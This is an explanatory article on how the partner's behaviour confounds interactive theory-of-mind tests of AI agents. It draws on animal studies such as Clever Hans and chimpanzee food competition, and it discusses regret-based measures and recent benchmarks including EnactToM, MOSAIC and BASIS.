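# Confounds in interactive tests of theory of mind in AI agents

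## What an interactive test of theory of mind is, and how the partner affects the score

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, believe and want, and to use this to predict or influence them. The term entered experimental psychology in 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. Researchers have since asked the same question about children, dogs, ravens and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Much of the work has focused on young children, partly because, according to *At the heart of human communication*, psychologists had a widely accepted measure for them, the false-belief test.

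In the best-known version, a child hears a story about Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where she will look for it. The correct answer is "in the basket", where Sally believes the marble is, rather than "in the box", where it actually is. If Anne hadn't moved the marble, these would be the same place, and the answer wouldn't show whether the child had separated Sally's belief from the facts.

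A static test, such as the Sally-Anne test, asks questions about a fixed story or transcript, and the answers don't change what happens in it. An interactive test puts the tested agent in a game, negotiation or conversation with a partner whose responses depend on what the agent does, and scores the outcome. For example, the agent hides a coin under one of two cups, the partner lifts one cup, and the agent keeps the coin if the partner picks the wrong one. Over twenty rounds, a good agent will try to predict where the partner will look, while the partner may watch for the agent's habits. Static tests measure literal theory of mind (correctly predicting or reporting another's behaviour or mental state), whereas interactive tests can measure functional theory of mind (choosing actions that suit the particular partner). However, the score in an interactive test also depends on how the partner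 behaves.

### The partner inside the score

A policy is the rule by which an agent or partner chooses actions from what it has seen. Write $\pi_A$ for the agent's policy, $\pi_P$ for the partner's, and $T$ for the task, meaning its starting position, its rules and its payoffs. One complete interaction, $\tau$, earns a reward $R(\tau)$. The score is the average reward over all the interactions that the three together could produce, each weighted by its probability:

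$$S(\pi_A, \pi_P, T) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\pi_A,\, \pi_P,\, T)}\,[R(\tau)]$$

A benchmark usually reports this number as a property of the agent. But look at a single step. In situation $s$ the agent takes action $a$, the partner takes action $b$ with probability $\pi_P(b \mid s)$, and the task then leads to a new situation $s'$. The agent does not control $b$, so the probability of each new situation, given its own action, is

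$$T_P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi_P(b \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

The partner's policy has disappeared into the rule by which the world changes. From the agent's side, a person who always lifts the left cup and a machine built to lift the left cup are the same thing. (If the partner remembers earlier rounds, $s$ has to include that memory, which the agent cannot see. This makes the environment harder to learn, but the partner is still part of it.)

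Some invented numbers for the coin game show how much the partner can affect the score. If the partner lifts the left cup 80% of the time, an agent that always hides the coin on the right keeps it in 80% of rounds. If the partner instead picks a cup at random, with equal odds, that agent keeps the coin in 50% of rounds, as would any other agent, however well it predicts people. Even the 80% score is weak evidence of how the agent plays, because an agent that had to notice the partner's bias would need a few rounds to do so and would on average score slightly lower than one that hides the coin on the right out of habit.

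A partner confound is a feature of the partner's behaviour that moves the score without any change in the agent's theory of mind. The main kinds are these:

- The partner is too predictable, so that a fixed habit or a simple tally of past moves does as well as any insight into what the partner is thinking.
- The partner is too helpful, and repairs the agent's mistakes, volunteers what the agent should have asked, or hands over the reward regardless.
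- The partner is too similar to the agent, most obviously when it is a copy of it (self-play), so that the two share habits and neither has to work the other out.
- The partner is open to persuasion by other means, such as flattery or sheer repetition, and gives way to an agent that has no idea what it believes or wants.
- The partner reasons at an unsuitable depth, so that an agent prepared for an opponent who thinks two moves ahead loses to one who does not think ahead at all.

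Confounds can hide an ability as well as counterfeit one. Both things happened in research on animals long before anyone tested a language model.

### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin named Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof. He appeared to add, spell, read the calendar and name musical notes. His owner, a schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, charged no admission, and in September 1904 a commission of thirteen people correctly concluded that no trick was involved.

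In *Clever Hans* (1911), Pfungst describes varying what the questioner knew and whether Hans, the horse, could see him. When Pfungst showed Hans cards with numbers on them, 98% of the answers were correct if the questioner knew the number, and 8% if nobody present could see the card. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 problems right, then 29 out of 31 when the experimenters repeated them knowing the answers. Tests with large blinders showed that Hans relied on seeing the questioner. He answered 89% correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not.

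Hans responded to two tiny movements by the questioner. After asking a question, the questioner involuntarily bent forward a little, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped.

Two of Pfungst's less famous findings matter just as much for test design. Von Osten's own blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could be sure whether Hans had peered round them. Hans got 72% of those trials right. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse could not see, so Hans seemed not to need his eyes. In a run of calendar questions to which the questioner did not know the answers, Hans still got 4 out of 14 right, apparently because the stable keeper was present and knew the dates, so someone other than the intended partner can affect the score.

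In terms of the formula, Pfungst held $\pi_A$ and $T$ fixed, changed $\pi_P$, and found that $S$ fell sharply. This is still the basic way to expose a partner confound. Theory of mind is harder to test because the skill is itself a way of reading a partner, so researchers have to decide which ways of reading count. Pfungst did not face this difficulty, since reading posture is plainly not arithmetic. Once he had found the cue, almost nobody except von Osten still believed the horse could do arithmetic.

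### Chimpanzees competing for food

By 2000, chimpanzees had done poorly in several experiments on whether they understand what others can see. When they could beg for food from either of two humans, they chose the one facing them if the other had her back turned, but chose at random if one had a bucket over his head. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, attributed the poor results partly to the partner. Chimpanzees normally compete for food that one animal can keep to itself, so a human who offers to share information about it is a very unusual partner for them.

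The remedy was to replace the helpful human with a rival ape. In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, Hare, Call and colleagues (2000) had a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee compete over two pieces of food in a room between them. Dominants took almost everything they could see and reach. When a barrier hid one piece from the dominant, subordinates went for that piece far more often than for the one in the open. The subordinates might have been watching which way the dominant moved, so the researchers gave them a head start and made them choose before the dominant came in. In some trials the researchers also shut the dominant's door, so there was no rival to watch. The subordinates still preferred the hidden piece. When the barrier was transparent, they chose equally between the two pieces, as Tomasello (2022) recounts in *Social cognition and metacognition in great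 apes*.

The 2001 experiments varied what the dominant had seen earlier, rather than what it could see at the time. Experimenters hid food on the subordinate's side of one of two barriers. The dominant either watched the hiding, missed it, or watched it and then missed the food being moved to the other barrier. Nine subordinates, tested in 33 pairings, got more of the food when the dominant had missed the hiding or the move. In a follow-up, the experimenters replaced the dominant that had watched with another that had not, and the subordinates again got more.

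The method stopped working when the experimenters hid two pieces of food and the dominant knew the true location of only one. Subordinates showed no preference for the other piece. Many dominants had meanwhile learned to win by watching where the subordinate went and following it. Eight of the ten did this often, and it happened in 34% of trials. Against a rival that always follows, it doesn't matter what the rival has seen, so a subordinate with perfect theory of mind would choose no better than one with none. Hare and colleagues also considered that the second piece might have weakened the competition, or that two hiding places were too much to keep track of. The experiment cannot separate these explanations from a lack of the ability being tested.

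### Minds or behaviour

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes doubts that even the successful experiments show mind-reading. In *Animal mindreading* (2014), she points out that a dominant animal that knows where the food is will probably get there sooner, and so leave the subordinate with less, whatever the subordinate thinks.

The head start in the 2001 study does not fully answer this. It let the subordinate make its first move without interference, but the dominant entered as soon as the subordinate's hand touched the floor of the middle cage, and the main measure was which animal ate the food. A cleaner measure is how often the subordinate stayed in its own cage, since the dominant's door was shut while the subordinate decided. Subordinates stayed more often when the dominant had watched the hiding than when it had seen nothing. They also stayed more often than when the dominant was misinformed,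 but that difference was not statistically significant. This is a problem because Hare and colleagues relied on the misinformed dominants to show that subordinates were not simply intimidated by having seen a rival at the door.

Tomasello's answer draws on a later game in which a chimpanzee subject and a competitor took turns choosing among three buckets. Both had watched food go into one bucket, and only the subject had watched food go into another. When the competitor had already chosen, out of the subject's sight, subjects avoided the bucket that both had seen filled. When the subject chose first, it picked at random between the two buckets with food. The competitor had no chance to stare or race, so there is much less reason to worry that its behaviour influenced the subject's choice. Heyes thinks the published reports of later experiments with this back-and-forth procedure omit too much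 for readers to judge the experiments' controls.

Her other objection would hold even if every dominant behaved identically. A subordinate may know, through learning or from birth, that a rival who was visible during the hiding tends to get the food, without needing to understand why. Replacing the dominant means the rule has to concern this particular rival rather than any rival, but it is still a rule about who was visible when. Povinelli and Vonk concluded in *Chimpanzee minds* (2003) that mental states add no explanatory power here, and that more experiments of the same design would not help.

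The case against behaviour rules rests on the range of behaviour they would have to explain. Tomasello describes chimpanzees that approached food by routes a human competitor could not see, and that chose a silent route when the competitor could have heard them. If chimpanzees understand what a competitor is aware of, that explains all of this behaviour, whereas a defender of behaviour rules has to add a rule for each new case. The first explanation has a real advantage in simplicity, but nobody knows which rules a chimpanzee has already learned from living in a group. Tomasello does not go as far as claiming that chimpanzees understand beliefs. Tests that require apes to act on another's false belief have consistently come out negative, and the positive results come from measuring where apes look.

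Townrow and Krupenye reported that bonobos point to hidden food more often when their human partner does not know where it is. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, objected that in the warm-up trials, an experimenter who had seen the food being hidden handed it over whether or not the ape pointed. The bonobos could have learned from this partner that they did not need to point.

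Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues (2025), in *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?*, used programmed rivals instead. Chimpanzees used a touchscreen to chase animated prey against a gorilla that hunted only dogs and an elephant that hunted only rabbits. Some training trials contained two dogs, one for the gorilla and one left over for the ape, so that the apes could not simply learn to avoid dogs whenever they saw the gorilla. In the test, fifteen chimpanzees did not pick the uncontested prey more often than chance. Because the rivals were scripted, the experimenters knew what they were doing, but the result does not show whether the apes could not work out a rival's preferences or did not treat the cartoon gorilla and elephant as rivals at all.

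### The same task for an artificial agent

Competitive feeding appealed to AI researchers because it has an obvious quantity to maximise. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020; work dating from 2019) used a small grid world with a subordinate, a dominant and one item of food. The subordinate was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward. It gained 1,000 points for eating food outside the dominant's field of view, lost 1,000 for eating food inside it, and lost a tenth of a point at each time step. The dominant learned nothing and was a clear case of a partner as part of the environment. Its position and the direction it faced determined whether the subordinate gained or lost 1,000 points by eating the food.

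After 20 million steps of training, the best version took the food in about 93% of the cases where it should and left it in about 99% of the cases where it should not. Aru and Vicente (2018), in *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?*, described such an agent only as behaving "as if" it took account of what the dominant could see. Labash and colleagues called the achievement "level 0" perspective taking, because their agent had practised the same task for thousands of episodes, while children and chimpanzees pass comparable tests without training.

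So a small network can learn from rewards alone to avoid food that the dominant is watching. This doesn't show that chimpanzees learned it that way, but it does show that the behaviour need not come from an understanding of minds. In three of the four versions of the network that Labash and colleagues trained, a simple decoder could recover from the internal activity whether the dominant saw the food. That activity could be described as representing what another agent sees or as representing geometry, and the decoder's success doesn't favour either description.

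### Why one success cannot decide

Let $x$ stand for everything an agent has observed of its partner and the scene. A mind-reader first infers a mental state, $m = f(x)$, and then acts on it, $a = g(m)$. A behaviour-reader acts directly on the observations, $a = h(x)$. Because the mind-reader infers $m$ only from $x$, a behaviour-reader with the rule $h(x) = g(f(x))$ would take the same action in every situation. Heyes quotes such a rule for the false-belief test from the psychologist Josef Perner. Roughly, someone who saw an object put in one place, and did not see it moved to another, will go to the first place when they want it. This rule correctly predicts where Sally will look without mentioning belief.

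Evidence can still help decide between the two accounts. Even if they agree on every case tried so far, they can predict different behaviour in new cases, because an animal or a network has to get its rule from somewhere. A good test therefore uses a cue that the agent has never seen linked to anyone's behaviour, and whose meaning it can know only from its own experience. In the goggles method, proposed by Heyes, an animal is given two screens that look alike from a distance except for the colour of their borders. One is see-through and the other is opaque, and the animal learns which is which by looking through them. It then watches a competitor behind one of the screens. It can't have learned from watching earlier competitors what the colour of the border means for someone else.

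Human infants seem to use their own experience with a barrier to infer what others can see. Karg and colleagues (2015) describe an experiment in which infants tried on opaque or see-through blindfolds. Those who had worn the opaque kind were afterwards less likely to follow the gaze of a blindfolded adult. There is less evidence from animals. Heyes mentions a pilot study that found no such effect in chimpanzees, but it tested only two or three animals, with 16 to 24 trials each, which is too little to conclude much from. A study of dogs also had a negative result (*Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access*).

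Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* that tests of language models should check for learned associations as well as simple shortcuts, and that the case for theory of mind should rest on several kinds of evidence. When a model answers questions about stories, testers can check for these by varying the stories. In an interactive test, they also need to vary the partner. If they use the same partner throughout, they may miss that the agent's success depends on that partner, just as the commission that watched the horse Clever Hans found no trick and missed his reliance on cues from his questioner.

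## The view that adapting to a partner is the ability to measure

A mind-reader and a behaviour-reader can make the same move in every round of a game. One response is to measure how well an agent adapts to whatever partner it has, instead of asking which of the two it is. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They call most theory-of-mind tests for language models "broken" because testers score what a model predicts about others and ignore what it then does.

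Riemer and colleagues start from how psychologists test people. People mostly act on their predictions of others. Someone who expects a colleague to be an hour late, for example, doesn't usually sit waiting in the meeting room. Psychologists can therefore ask for a prediction instead of watching what the person does. Language models may not act on their predictions in this way. A model produces one piece of text when asked what its partner will do and another when asked for its own move, and the first need not influence the second. Riemer and colleagues cite Bubeck and colleagues, who noticed that GPT-4's explanations could be compelling and still have little to do with how it had reached its answers. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the problem as a "knowing-doing gap". A high prediction score could persuade someone to let a model act on people's behalf when it isn't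 ready to.

### Literal loss and functional regret

Suppose that an agent and its partner play $H$ rounds. The partner makes the moves $b_1,\dots,b_H$, and the agent predicts $\hat b_1,\dots,\hat b_H$. The literal theory of mind loss is the distance between the two:

$$L_{\text{literal}} = D\big(\phi(b_1,\dots,b_H),\; \phi(\hat b_1,\dots,\hat b_H)\big)$$

The function $\phi$ turns moves into whatever the tester cares about, such as goals or beliefs, and $D$ measures how far apart the results are. In the experiments by Riemer and colleagues, $\phi$ leaves the moves unchanged, and $D$ is the percentage of moves that the agent got wrong.

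The functional measure takes no account of predictions. Let $r_t$ be the agent's reward in round $t$, and $r_t^*$ the reward that the best possible policy against this particular partner would earn. The functional regret is the total shortfall:

$$\Delta_{\text{functional}}(\pi_A, \pi_P) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} (r_t^* - r_t)$$

Regret removes some of the partner's influence on the score, because an easy partner raises both the agent's score and the score it is compared with. In the coin game, an agent that hides the coin at random from the partner who favours the left cup keeps it in 50% of rounds when it could keep it in 80%, so its regret is 0.3 coins per round. Against a partner who picks cups at random, every agent has an average regret of zero, which is correct because there was nothing to adapt to.

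Regret against one partner still can't expose a lucky habit. The agent that always hides the coin on the right has no regret against the left-lifting partner either. Riemer and colleagues therefore add a measure of how much a task rewards adaptation. Draw two partners at random from those in the test, find the best policy against the first, and play it against the second:

$$I = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_P',\,\pi_P''}\left[\frac{\Delta_{\text{functional}}(\pi_A'^{\,*},\, \pi_P'')}{H}\right]$$

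Here $\pi_A'^{\,*}$ is the best policy against the first partner, $\pi_P'$. For example, in rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and there are three possible partners, who each play only one move. If the first partner plays Rock, the best policy is to always play Paper. If the second partner also plays Rock, the regret of this policy is 0. If the second partner plays Paper, every round is a tie and the regret is 1 per round. If the second partner plays Scissors, the agent loses every round when it could have won, and the regret is 2 per round. The average is 1.0 per round, so an agent with a fixed habit will do badly across the three partners.

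The value of $I$ depends on the set of partners as well as on the game, and it is zero in one of the paper's experiments. Riemer and colleagues also used the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players get 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets 0. Defecting is the best reply to a partner who always cooperates and to one who always defects. An agent facing only these two partners has no reason to find out which one it has, and a model could accumulate a large regret just by cooperating.

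### One hundred rounds against Rock

In the main experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always made the same move, which the researchers chose at random. In early trials, common open models had chosen the three moves about equally often, even against a partner that had played only Rock. Choosing the moves equally often wins, ties and loses a third of the rounds each, for an average score of 0 per round. The best policy scores 1, so the regret is 1.0 per round.

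Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, predicted 96.8% of its partner's moves. If it had played the best reply to each prediction, its regret would have been 0.048 per round. Its actual regret was 0.971, statistically indistinguishable from random play. For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple learning program that keeps a table of how well each move has scored after each combination of moves in the previous round, and tries moves it has little data on. Its regret was 0.083 per round, or about 8 points over the whole game. A companion program that only counted past moves predicted 97.4% of the partner's moves.

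Uniform play is the Nash equilibrium of the game, the one policy that no opponent can exploit. Riemer and colleagues accept that an agent should play this way in a closed world of optimal players. But language models mostly deal with people, and an agent that guards against exploitation by someone who has played Rock ninety times in a row gives up a point per round. There is also no evidence that Llama 2 played uniformly to avoid being exploited.

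The prediction score has a weakness, however. To get a prediction, the researchers gave the model a list of sentences recording what each player had chosen in each round, stopped partway through the last sentence, and checked which move the model rated most likely to come next. This is easy after fifty sentences ending in the same word. To get the model's own move, they ended the prompt with a question. When they used a question to get predictions too, the accuracy of another open model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, fell from 96.7% to 59.6%. Its regret was then 0.881, compared with 0.606 if it had followed its predictions, so the gap was much smaller than before. Part of the original gap therefore came from the difference between continuing a repetitive text and answering a question, as Riemer and colleagues more or less say.

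They went on to try newer models and other prompts. These are some of the results for the same game and the same kind of partner:

| Agent | Moves predicted | Regret per round if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, reasoning step by step | 33.5% | 0.998 | 0.648 |
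| Llama 3 70B Instruct, reasoning step by step | 39.3% | 0.911 | 0.213 |
| Mistral Large 2, with its own prediction in the prompt | 94.6% | 0.081 | 0.126 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

In the last row, the DeepSeek model, trained to reason before answering, played about as well as the simple program but got more than a third of its predictions wrong. So a model can do well on either score and badly on the other. Some of the wrong predictions may be an artefact of the prompt's wording, though. The step-by-step prompt asked which option the other player had chosen and then added "Choose the best action by thinking step by step", which a model could easily take as a request for its own best move.

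Another experiment gave Llama 3 70B the partner's actual next move, so the model only had to find the winning reply in a table of payoffs. The moves had neutral names such as J and F, so it couldn't rely on knowing that Paper beats Rock. Its regret was 0.238, or 0.153 when the prompt also urged it to maximise its points. Deleting the payoff table lowered the regret further, to 0.103, perhaps because the model then copied whatever had won before. This supports the claim that a good prediction score doesn't guarantee good play, since the model played imperfectly even when given a perfect prediction. It also means that high regret can come from trouble with a long prompt or a payoff table rather than from a social failing.

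In another set of games, the partners reacted to the agent. In rock-paper-scissors, the partner always played the move that would have beaten the agent's last one. The simple program had a regret of 0.224 against this partner, while the DeepSeek model had 0.906, although it had done very well against a constant partner. In the "battle of the sexes", two players gain only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. Here the partner copied the agent's last choice, and the DeepSeek model had much lower regret than the program (0.045 against 0.468).

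All of these models are well behind those of late 2026, so the figures shouldn't be used to describe current ones. The finding that a tester can't infer one score from the other still holds.

### Does it matter how the agent adapts?

The main objection is that the simple learning program has better functional theory of mind than any Llama model by the regret measure, even though it does not represent a partner at all, let alone what a partner believes or wants. A scripted partner as simple as the one that always plays Rock tests whether an agent can adapt to a pattern. Replacing that partner with a slot machine on which one of three levers always pays would not have changed the task.

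Riemer and colleagues reply that a capability should be defined by the problem it solves, separately from the method used to solve it. They would include an explicit model of other minds in the definition only if it allowed behaviour that is otherwise impossible. In reinforcement learning it doesn't, because agents that model their environment and agents that only learn which actions earn reward can express exactly the same policies. The same point applies to Perner's rule for the false-belief test.

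The reply works with respect to possible policies. But as with animals, two agents that have done equally well so far may perform differently with the next partner. Even someone who cares only about solving the problem therefore has a reason to ask how the agent solves it.

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) provides evidence on this from repeated hide-and-seek. In each of 50 rounds, both players chose one of two options. The seeker gained a point if the choices matched and lost one if they didn't, and the hider got the reverse. Some opponents were simple scripts. Others were programs that formed explicit beliefs about what the tested agent would do next, and the more sophisticated ones also reasoned about how the agent was learning. Because the researchers wrote each program's rules, they could look up its beliefs at any moment and compare them with the agent's reports.

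One model that the researchers trained by reinforcement learning scored 38.3 points per match as seeker and 33.4 as hider against an opponent that repeats a winning choice and switches after a loss. That result alone would suggest a superb player. Against an opponent that reasons about the agent's learning, however, the model scored 1.0 and 0.5, roughly what it would get by flipping a coin, and against GPT-5.4 it lost 8.6 and 17.5. The researchers had no matching results from before the training, so these figures don't show how much of this pattern the training caused. Riemer and colleagues had conceded that training would easily fix the failures in their games, and these results show how narrow such a fix can be.

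Xie and colleagues also trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to imitate good choices. It then played better in both roles against the opponent it had trained on. But when they asked it what that kind of opponent believed, on a small sample of six recorded games, its answers were less accurate than a fixed guess.

GPT-5.4 used correct information well but had trouble obtaining it. When the researchers gave it the opponent's true beliefs, it made the best available choice 96.3% of the time, up from 66.7%, over 54 decisions. When it had to infer those beliefs from past rounds, its reports of them were worse than a fixed guess, and asking for the reports didn't reliably improve its predictions of the next move. Llama 2 in rock-paper-scissors had a correct prediction and didn't use it, but a regret score would count both failures as poor adaptation.

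These problems do not refute the definition of functional theory of mind, but they show that a regret score is only as informative as the set of partners used to compute it. Riemer and colleagues do call for richer games, such as Hanabi and Codenames, in which players must work out what others know from the clues they give. Nobody can compute the best possible policy in such games, so testers would have to use raw reward instead. For any one partner, this changes the measure only by a constant, as Riemer and colleagues say, but the constant differs between partners. If agents were tested with different sets of partners, a higher average reward could again reflect easier partners rather than a better agent.

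### EnactToM: household tasks with secrets

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) is a test in which the partners do have something to know. Its 300 tasks, most of them for three agents, take place in simulated three-dimensional homes. No agent can enter every room or send more than a few messages, and each has private facts, called secrets. A team succeeds if the house ends up in the right state, for example with a certain cabinet open and a bowl on the right table. Afterwards, each agent answers questions about what its teammates know, which gives a literal score for the same tasks.

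In one failed task, the team had to put a picture frame on a particular cabinet in the kitchen. Only the first agent knew which cabinet, and it couldn't enter the kitchen. The second agent knew where the frame was. The first agent spent 15 turns on other jobs before telling anyone which cabinet to use. By then the second agent had guessed a cabinet and sent the third agent to put the frame there, and the messages had run out. Either the first agent didn't consider that the others lacked this information, or it didn't think telling them was urgent.

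Half of the tasks form a hard set. Juneja and colleagues ran each task three times with each of seven models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, o3, Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. No model solved any hard task in all three runs, but on average the models correctly answered 45.0% of the belief questions on those tasks.

These two numbers are scored differently. The 0.0% requires three successes out of three, while the 45.0% is an average over single runs. In single runs, the models solved about 5% of the hard tasks on average, and each model solved between 10% and 22.5% of them at least once. If the belief questions also required three successes out of three, the 45.0% would fall to about 16%. The gap is large under either scoring method, but the zero itself adds little information. A team that succeeds 5% of the time will succeed three times in a row on about one task in 8,000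 if the runs are independent. The percentages and error bars are also consistent with about 40 tasks in each set rather than 150, and no successes in 40 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

On the standard set, the gap isn't consistently in the expected direction, and only o3 and GPT-5.4-mini clearly reported better than they acted. Gemini Flash solved 42.5% of tasks in single runs but answered only 27.5% of the belief questions correctly. Gemini Pro solved 39.2% and also answered 27.5%, while GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both. All seven models did better on the belief questions in the hard set than in the standard set, with Gemini Pro rising from 27.5% to 63.3%. The hard set's questions must have been easier in some way, so the gap there partly reflects easier questions as well as harder tasks.

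### What the revealed secrets control for

A team could fail a household task because no agent can find the fridge. To rule this out, Juneja and colleagues ran each candidate task with every secret revealed to every agent, and rejected it if the team still failed. When tasks were generated without this check, 51% were unsolvable even with full information. The researchers attribute failure on the remaining tasks to theory of mind.

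That claim is too strong, because revealing the secrets removes several difficulties at once. Agents that all know everything have little need to talk. When the secrets are private, an agent must work out what its teammates don't know, but it must also decide which fact to send first, route it through whoever can pass it on, save a message for later and fit all this into a longer plan. Juneja and colleagues allow twice as many turns and messages as in the control run, which helps with the length of the task but not with the planning.

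In another of their examples, an agent knew which table a glass belonged on but could message only one teammate. It tried to tell a different teammate, and the system blocked the message and named the one the agent could reach. The agent then sent that teammate a less important fact and tried the forbidden route again. The researchers count this as a failure of theory of mind, but it could equally be a failure to remember the rule the system had just given.

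They also checked 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 to breakdowns in sharing and using knowledge, but this check has the same weakness. In eight of the 37, an agent did its physical job but never made sure that the right teammate knew. Success depends only on the state of the house, so that lapse can't have caused the failure unless the teammate needed the information for a further action.

The researchers also relaxed the rule against including advice on how to coordinate in the secrets. The success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%, which shows that working out how to coordinate is part of the difficulty. But with an instruction such as "ask your teammate to open the fridge and pass on the result", the agent no longer has to plan or to reason about its teammate. A more precise control would be to tell each agent correctly what its teammates know and don't know, while keeping the secrets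 private and the message limits in force. The original failures probably came from tracking knowledge if teams then succeeded, and from planning if they still failed. Xie and colleagues did something close to this when they gave GPT-5.4 its opponent's beliefs.

### How far the low scores were built in

A coding agent wrote the tasks, using earlier tasks as examples. For the hard set, 90% of those examples were tasks that GPT-5.4, a Claude Sonnet model or DeepSeek-V3.2 had failed. The acceptance test then kept a new task only if the target model failed it with the secrets hidden and passed it with them revealed. Low scores on these tasks are therefore partly a result of how the tasks were selected.

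The selection doesn't fully explain the low scores. Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and o3 weren't among the models whose failures guided the generator, and they did just as badly on the hard set. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose failures did guide it, had the highest single-run score, at 8.3%. So the generator seems to have found difficulties that models share, which is useful to someone trying to improve a model. But the scores don't measure how often the same models would fail at ordinary cooperation, because the tasks aren't a sample of it.

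Juneja and colleagues do not specify which models played the teammates. They report one score and one running cost per model, which suggests that every agent in a team was a copy of the same model. If so, these are self-play results, and each score measures a team's performance. In the picture-frame task, for example, the second agent could have asked which cabinet was right before sending anyone to it, which might have made up for the first agent's silence. To measure what one agent contributes, a tester would have to change the model playing that agent and keep its teammates fixed.

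### Other evidence on reporting and acting

*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, August 2026) introduced MOSAIC, a game that separates two partners' contributions more clearly. One agent knows which of two boxes holds a reward and must lead the other agent to it or away from it through movement, gaze, facial expressions and occasional speech. After ten rounds, the box nearer to the second agent opens. The researchers measured how clearly the first agent's movements and gaze pointed to a box and, separately, whether the second agent chose that box.

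Yan and colleagues tested eleven models that process both images and text, none with more than 15 billion parameters, so the results don't cover the strongest models of the time. Most of the models gave no coherent signals. InternVL3.5 14B gave coherent signals, at least when it was supposed to help, but the second agent's choices bore almost no relation to them. A tester who saw only the final score would have blamed the first agent for the second agent's failure. Some other models got respectable scores by always preferring the same side, which worked whenever the reward happened to be there. The study had no human players for comparison, but a hybrid system with a hand-built theory-of-mind module did well in every condition, so it is possible to play the game well.

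*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a more everyday case, in which a user asks for the wrong thing. In one example, a program can't find a software package, and the user asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment. The benchmark contains 390 such cases, and another language model grades the solutions. It dates from February 2026 but now includes newer models.

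The researchers either asked models only for a solution or also told them to infer what the user believed and use this in the solution. Most models did better when told to infer the user's beliefs. GPT-5.6-Sol gained 13 points out of 100 on average, and a general instruction to think step by step helped it much less. Giving models a description of some other user's beliefs made their solutions worse, so the content of the belief mattered as well as the extra thought. The models evidently had some ability to infer users' beliefs that they didn't use unless prompted, which is the kind of gap Riemer and colleagues warned about. The gain may also have come from asking about the user's beliefs, because this hints that one of them is mistaken.

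No partner responds to the model in BASIS, although the benchmark's full title includes the word "interactive". The user's side of the conversation is a fixed, machine-written record of at most ten turns. This rules out partner confounds, since no helpful user can make up for a bad answer. But because the record is fixed, Ruan and colleagues can show only whether a model acts on what it infers about a user, not whether it would change its approach if the user objected.

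## The view that scores must be checked against what the partner thinks and wants

Riemer and colleagues would be satisfied with an agent that adapts well to its partner, however it does so. Other researchers think that neither a good outcome nor a fluent conversation shows that the agent represented its partner. An agent might get a good deal on a contract by proposing the usual terms to someone who happened to like them. To rule this out, the partner must have a hidden state that the researcher knows but nobody told the agent, such as which clause the partner cares about most, and the researcher must score whether the agent worked it out.

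### Matching people's answers or their methods

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement about whether these models have theory of mind to an ambiguity in what that means. People see someone's actions, $A$, and attribute a mental state, $M$, by some mental procedure $f$, so that $M = f(A)$. A language model given the same actions produces its own answer, $M' = f'(A)$. One researcher may credit the model with theory of mind for giving the same answers as people ($M' = M$), while another may also require it to reach them in the same way ($f' = f$).

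Hu and colleagues use multiplication as an analogy. Suppose a program looks up every problem in a table, and someone adds the right answer whenever it gets one wrong. Its test scores will keep rising, but it will never learn to multiply. The same can happen with theory-of-mind tests if a company trains a model on the items it failed. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and recommend testing open models that nobody updates after the test comes out.

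They also imagine an engineer who builds a robot to pass the mirror test. In this test, a child or animal with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror, and passes by touching its own forehead. The robot raises its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. It passes, but this doesn't show that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is worthless for children.

Comparing methods is harder than comparing answers. Psychologists disagree about what $f$ is in people. Some think people have a theory of how mental states cause actions and run it backwards, while others think people imagine themselves in the other person's position, or read mental states directly from what they see. Hu and colleagues also accept that it's unclear what would make a neural network's computation "the same" as a person's. In practice, a tester can check whether a model applies a principle it has learned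 to new situations. In AGENT, one of the benchmarks they recommend, a model might learn from scenes in which a character crosses a bridge to avoid walking around a pit, and then be tested on scenes in which the character saves effort by going through a hole in a barrier.

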